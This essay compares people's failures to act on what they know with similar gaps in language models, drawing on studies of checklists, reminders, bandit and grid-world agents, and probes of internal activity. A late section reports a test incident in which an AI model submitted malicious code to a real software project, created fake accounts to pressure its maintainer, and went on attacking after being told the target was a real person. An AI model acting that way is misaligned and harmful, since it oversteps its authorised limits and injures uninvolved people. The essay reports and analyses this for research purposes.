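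Two experiments suggest that checklists can work when teams use them. In Norway, Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the surgical checklist to departments in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest. The teams missed 23% of the key steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had a checklist for the crisis. This is good evidence about unused knowledge because the same teams worked with and without checklists, but simulations can't show how many real patients the checklists would save.

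### Changing the situation in advance

People can also change their surroundings beforehand so that they don't need the knowledge when they choose. Duckworth, Gendler and Gross (2016), in *Situational Strategies for Self-Control*, argue that this is often easier than trying to suppress an urge directly, which is hard. On their account, an urge builds in stages. A person enters a situation, notices something in it, finds it attractive and only then feels a strong pull. Acting early in this sequence takes less effort, so a dieter does better to avoid the bakery than to resist the cakes once inside.

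*The skill of self-control* (Bermúdez, 2021) describes Tom, who is saving for a house and sees a rare Burgundy on sale while shopping for groceries. He imagines opening the door of his new home, then tries to concentrate on his shopping list. Neither works, so he phones his husband, who tells him they have enough wine. Tom remembers his goal throughout, so a text message reminding him of the house would probably have added little. If he had ordered the groceries online from a saved list, he might never have seen the bottle. Bermúdez concludes that people who become skilled at resisting temptation end up having to resist less often, because they learn to prevent temptation from arising.

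In a 2016 experiment, Duckworth and colleagues asked some high-school students to change their surroundings to help them study, such as by putting their phones out of sight. Other students tried to resist distractions by willpower. After a week, the first group reported more success with their study goals. However, the students judged their own success and knew what the researchers had asked them to try.

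The evidence is better for changes that somebody else makes. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86% among these employees, compared with 49% among those who had joined the year before and had to sign up. Employees no longer had to remember that they wanted to save. The change also enrolled people who had no wish to save, so not all of the 37-point difference came from knowledge or values that people already had.

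Changing the situation can prevent any of the four failures, but someone still has to use the knowledge at least once. The host could order all her party food from a nut-free bakery, provided she thinks of the allergy when she chooses the bakery. She can make that choice at home with the guest list in front of her, and then she doesn't have to remember the allergy each time she orders food for a dinner.

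### What lasts, and what people stop noticing

| Remedy | Strength of the evidence | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing examples | Good for learning, thinner for everyday choices | Benefits are larger on immediate tests than on later ones |
| If-then plans | Many trials, but the average is probably too high | Diet studies followed people for between a week and two years |
| Reminders | Large field trials with small and uneven effects | Uncertain once the messages stop |
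| Checklists | Strong in simulations, conflicting in hospitals | Depends on continued support |
| Changing the situation | Strong for automatic enrolment, weaker for people's own arrangements | As long as the arrangement stays in place |

Even automatic enrolment loses some of its effect. James Choi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it raises long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income, partly because people take the money out when they change jobs.

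The effect of a checklist can fade after coaching ends. In a large trial in India, Katherine Semrau and colleagues (2017) gave birth attendants a checklist and regular visits from a coach. After two months, attendants with the checklist carried out 73% of the recommended practices, compared with 42% for those without it. Four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%. The programme got attendants to use more of what they knew, but it did not reduce deaths or serious complications.

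One weakness of reminders is that people stop noticing them. A 2006 review found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about drugs. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often sensible, but a doctor who dismisses warnings all day may also dismiss one that matters. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became less likely to accept a reminder as the number per visit rose, especially when many were repeats. Karlan and colleagues' *Getting to the Top of the Mind* (2016), the published version of the savings study, found no evidence that additional late reminders had any further effect.

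An unusual cue may be easier to notice. Todd Rogers and Katherine Milkman (2016) gave coffee-shop customers a flyer with a coupon that was valid two days later. Some of the flyers also mentioned that a toy alien would be sitting by the till that day as a reminder. Of the customers who got these flyers, 24% used the coupon, compared with 17% of the others. Customers would presumably stop noticing an alien that sat there every day.

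If-then plans might be less vulnerable to this. Someone who repeatedly responds to a cue with the same action may form a habit and no longer need to think about either. But a habit can also prevent people from using what they know. A host who has trained herself to say "a lemon tart" will probably say it even when a guest can't eat eggs.

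## Do language models also fail to act on what they know?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also answer a question correctly and then act as if they did not know the answer. Researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap", much like the know-do gap in medicine. The gap matters more now that many models work as *agents*, which take actions, such as searching the web or moving through a game, and then see the results.

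Asking the host at the till about the allergy might remind her of it and change what she buys. Models are easier to test in this respect, because a researcher can ask one copy the question and give another copy the choice, so the question can't act as a reminder. Each copy's response in effect provides one row of an access table.

### Three ways to find out what a model knows

Suppose a model orders the dessert for the host's dinner. It has her emails, one of which mentions the allergy, and it orders the walnut cake. Researchers could check in three ways whether it knew about the allergy:

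- They could give another copy the same emails and ask whether any guest has an allergy.
- They could record the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes the emails, and train a simple classifier to tell from the numbers whether a guest has an allergy.
- They could look for the allergy in the reasoning that many models write before they act.

If the other copy answers correctly, the model has the information, because a suitable question brings it out. If the written reasoning mentions the allergy, the information came up before the order, so the model did not fail to retrieve it. A classifier provides the weakest evidence because it shows only that the information is somewhere in the model's internal numbers.

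The size of the gap therefore depends on the test. If the other copy names the allergic friend but the reasoning never mentions him, a test based on the copy's answer counts this as unused knowledge, while a test based on the reasoning counts it as missing knowledge.

### Correct reasoning, wrong button

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's written reasoning with what it did next. The model played a game in which each of several buttons gives a random reward, and some give more on average than others. A good player has to try unfamiliar buttons in case one is better. A standard rule scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks as the player presses it more often. The player presses the button with the highest score, which means trying every button before settling on a favourite.

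Gemma2 27B, a Google model from 2024, had to write out this calculation before each choice. It identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Later researchers have used the same approach to measure how often a model acts on correct reasoning:

share acted on = cases with correct reasoning and correct action ÷ cases with correct reasoning

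For Gemma2 this is 21% if its action percentages cover only the cases with correct reasoning, or about 24% (21 ÷ 87) if they cover all cases. The paper can be read either way.

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then following it. Small models often work out that the answer is in another section but then repeat the same search. The researchers used the measure to test their model on a game with three buttons. Each model played 64 games of 50 turns.

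| | Reasoning correct | Reasoning and action correct | Share acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperGuide-7B | 16.5% | 8.3% | 8.3 ÷ 16.5 = 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without the training | 13.7% | 5.7% | 5.7 ÷ 13.7 = 41.6% |

If PaperGuide-7B had acted on its correct reasoning only as often as the untrained model did, it would have got both the reasoning and the action right in 0.416 × 16.5%, or 6.9%, of turns. So about 1.2 points of the rise from 5.7% to 8.3% came from better reasoning, and 1.4 points came from acting on it more often.

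These are still poor results. A model that ignored its reasoning and pressed one of the three buttons at random would press the one its reasoning favored 33% of the time. Both models also identified the right button less often than random guessing would, which suggests that many of their answers contained no usable scores. Because the models reasoned correctly on different turns, PaperGuide-7B may have had easier turns.

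The gap may also be narrower than its name suggests. When Schmied and colleagues made sure Gemma2 27B tried every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard rule. It could choose well among buttons it had already tried, and its main problem was that it did not explore.

### Changes of mind in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed the choices of gpt-oss-20b while it was still reasoning. The model had to find its way through a small grid with walls, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before every move, it saw the whole grid and whether it had the key.

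Okcu and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate from the model's internal activity where it "believed" it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also estimated, from its moves, how much it valued each position. They then defined the belief-action gap as

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the actual move

Both expected values use the probabilities from the classifiers. If the best move has an expected value of 0.8 and the model chooses one with an expected value of 0.36, the gap is 0.44. One could check the host's purchase the same way by comparing the expected utility of each cake under her own probabilities.

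The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning, and 0.268 after it reasoned. But the classifiers were less accurate at locating the model after it had reasoned. In situations they had not been trained on, they identified the exact cell 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's actions fit its beliefs better without making those beliefs more precise.

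Part of this drop may come from the method. If the classifiers spread their probabilities over many cells, the expected values of the four moves will tend to be closer together, so even a careless move leaves a smaller gap. The estimated values were also poor before reasoning, when they predicted 29% of the model's moves, compared with 25% for guessing among the four.

The results from the middle of the reasoning are more convincing. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points and made it choose. The probability it gave to its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, and its preference typically settled about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the model stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens (short pieces of text). Written reasoning can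 therefore continue long after the choice is effectively made.

For some decisions, the researchers also asked six questions about the current situation at each point. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. Of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, 66 happened while all six answers stayed correct. In three other examples, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such moves are.

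Okcu and colleagues found the model very open to suggestion when they added a sentence saying that its second-favourite move was correct. It switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only about 10% of cases.

### Right about the facts, wrong about the action

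A model that has to work from a long history may know each fact and still choose badly. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested this with 18 systems and 19,663 situations from text games, customer service and other tasks. Seventeen of the systems pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 reasons first. For each situation, Li and colleagues asked the system what to do next and, separately, a few factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked.

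For the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. This figure overstates the gap because it rises with the number of situations in which a system gets the facts right. GPT-6.1 got all the facts right in 94% of situations. If its mistakes had nothing to do with the facts, about 94% of them would have followed correct answers, but the actual figure was 85%. How often a system acts correctly when it has the facts right is a more informative measure. The table includes JEV, a commercial system that answers without reasoning.

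| | All facts right | Correct action when all facts were right | Correct action when a fact was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 94.3% | 89.5% | 70.1% |
| JEV | 83.3% | 79.2% | 61.9% |

GPT-6.1 sometimes had the facts right but made a move that was marked wrong. In a household game, 34% of these moves were as good as the listed answer, and in a cooking game 96% were.

The remaining errors could still come from facts that the researchers had not asked about. To rule this out, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which the questions covered everything that mattered. Each situation had four rules in a fixed order, and the system had to apply the first one whose condition was met. The history established eight facts, only four of which were relevant to the rules. JEV answered questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly, but its choices depended on how it received them:

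| What JEV received | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| The history | 79.1% |
| The history and a list of the four irrelevant facts | 75.1% |
| The history and its own earlier answers | 96.8% |
| The history and a list of the four relevant facts | 97.4% |
| All eight facts without the history | 100% |

Giving JEV its own answers removed most of its errors, although the answers contained only information it could already work out from the history. This was an application failure, because JEV could find each fact but did not combine them when it had to choose. In half of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one whose condition was also met.

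Other systems failed for different reasons. Clef, an open model from Cloudflare, often acted on true but irrelevant facts, and removing these facts raised its accuracy by 33 points, to 92%. GPT-6.1 chose correctly 93% of the time, and most of its errors came from misreading the history. Its own answers did not help it choose better because they contained the same misreadings.

Lists of facts helped less in realistic situations. Most systems gained only 2 to 5 points from their own answers. JEV's answers corrected about a third of the wrong choices it had made despite having all the facts right, but they also turned some correct choices into wrong ones.

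In the household game, JEV often lacked a suitable next step, or sub-goal. An agent that has to put a clean plate on a table might need to find the plate, wash it or carry it to the table, depending on what it has already done. In 644 such situations, JEV chose correctly 72% of the time. Giving it a list of the facts a planner would need raised its accuracy by 5 points, while telling it the next sub-goal raised it by 16.

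Only some of JEV's wrong actions were cases of unused knowledge. When Li and colleagues asked it for the next sub-goal, it was right only 67% of the time. In 41% of the cases where it chose the wrong action, it got the facts right but named the wrong sub-goal, so it lacked knowledge of what to do next. In another 37%, it got both the facts and the sub-goal right when asked separately but still chose the wrong action.

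GPT-6.1 showed the opposite pattern, naming the expected sub-goal in only 35% of these situations but choosing a correct action in 95%. It may have planned in steps that did not match the researchers' labels. Failing a question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge it needs to act. Similarly, a person may know which buttons to press in a video game but be unable to say without holding the controller.

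### Information that a classifier can read

The largest gaps come from comparing a model's answers with what a classifier can read from its internal activity. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. Doctors had judged that 144 of the cases involved a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that 256 were harmless. The model flagged 65 of the hazards in its answers, or 45.1%. A classifier trained on its internal activity separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtracted the first percentage from the second and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knew and what it did.

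The two numbers in this subtraction measure different things. The *AUROC* is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hazard a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so it depends only on the order of the scores. The share of hazards caught also depends on the cut-off, the score above which a case counts as a hazard.

Suppose a classifier gives two hazards scores of 0.4 and 0.3, and two harmless cases scores of 0.2 and 0.1. Both hazards score higher than both harmless cases, so the AUROC is 100%. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier catches no hazards, so its sensitivity is 0%. Subtracting sensitivity from AUROC would give a gap of 100 points, even though both figures come from the same classifier.

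It is fairer to compare the classifier and the model on the share of all cases they got right. The classifier got 96% right, and the model's answers got 70% (65 hazards and 216 harmless cases out of 400). Some of this 26-point gap comes from the scoring. The researchers counted a hazard as caught only if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor", so they missed answers that recommended contacting the patient's healthcare provider. With a refined scoring method, the model caught 72.9% of the hazards.

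The classifier's success may also be weak evidence of what the model knew. It was trained on the doctors' verdicts on other cases, which were never shown to the model, and it may have picked up on something other than danger. A doctor had written 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell invented cases from real ones would catch 92% of the hazards and clear 73% of the harmless cases, which gives an AUROC of about 83%. A classifier trained on the first of the model's 28 layers, where the model has done little with the text, reached 96%, so the words in each case may have been almost enough to separate the hazards from the harmless cases.

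A classifier can find information in a language model's internal activity even when the model doesn't use that information to produce its answers. Similarly, a blood test can show that a man has diabetes before he knows it.

Researchers can test whether a pattern in a model's activity affects its answers by changing the pattern. Basu and colleagues shifted the model's activity towards the pattern typical of hazards it had caught. The strongest shift corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. A weaker shift did no better than one in a random direction. Another method identified 3,695 features of the activity linked to hazards, but adjusting the 20 most strongly linked changed none of the model's answers.

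Okcu and colleagues had similar trouble in the grid world. They could tell from the model's activity how close it was to a decision, but when they tried to push it towards a particular move, it made that move only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as with a random push. They point out that the model might still use this information in ways their edits did not reach.

### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

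A model can also describe an action as harmful and then carry it out. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it had access to the internet. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and that the safeguards used in general-release models were switched off.

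Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Kumari reports that the model also continued the attack when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

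If the model had only failed to consider that the target might be real, this information should have stopped it. In its reasoning, the model often claimed without good grounds that the people were part of the simulation. This could be an application failure, in which the model follows a rule against harming people but does not recognize that the rule applies to this case. The claim could also have been an excuse for a choice the model had already made, since choices in the grid world were often settled before they appeared in the text. Or the model may have had little tendency to avoid harm, since a model can label an action harmful without tending to avoid it.

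Training can make a model behave better in situations it was not trained on. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test with fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits.

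Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Even when training carries over to other contexts, it changes the model, so its success does not show that the model already had a value and was failing to use it.

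### How far does the comparison with people go?

The closest parallel is with people who have all the facts but do not combine them. JEV did much better when it received its own answers in one place, just as Gick and Holyoak's students did better when a hint connected the tumour problem with a story they remembered. Schwarz knew everything he needed to avoid checkmate but did not combine it. The best remedy depends on the failure, in models as in people. JEV needed its facts collected, Clef needed fewer distractions, and GPT-6.1 needed to read the history more accurately.

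The comparison works less well for memory. In most of these tests, the facts were in the text the model had just received, whereas the host had to recall something she had learned years before. The model was more like a host who has a label in front of her that lists walnuts and doesn't take it into account. Gemma2 had to draw on its training for the scoring rule in the button game, but it was instructed to use that rule.

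Human motives have no clear counterpart in these experiments. Hunger can make a dieter want chocolate more, and the fear of losing customers can stop a doctor from giving the right treatment. Okcu and colleagues use "belief" and "preference" only as names for what they measure, and warn against taking them as evidence of human-like thought. So it is hard to say whether a model had a weighting failure, which requires it to act against its own view of how much something should count.

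The "I knew that already" test does not carry over to language models either. The host can remember what she knew when she bought the cake, and she may be more careful next time. Researchers who question a separate copy of a model are questioning one that did not make the choice and has no record of it. A correct answer from that copy shows what the model can do with the same text, but it does not affect what the other copy does.
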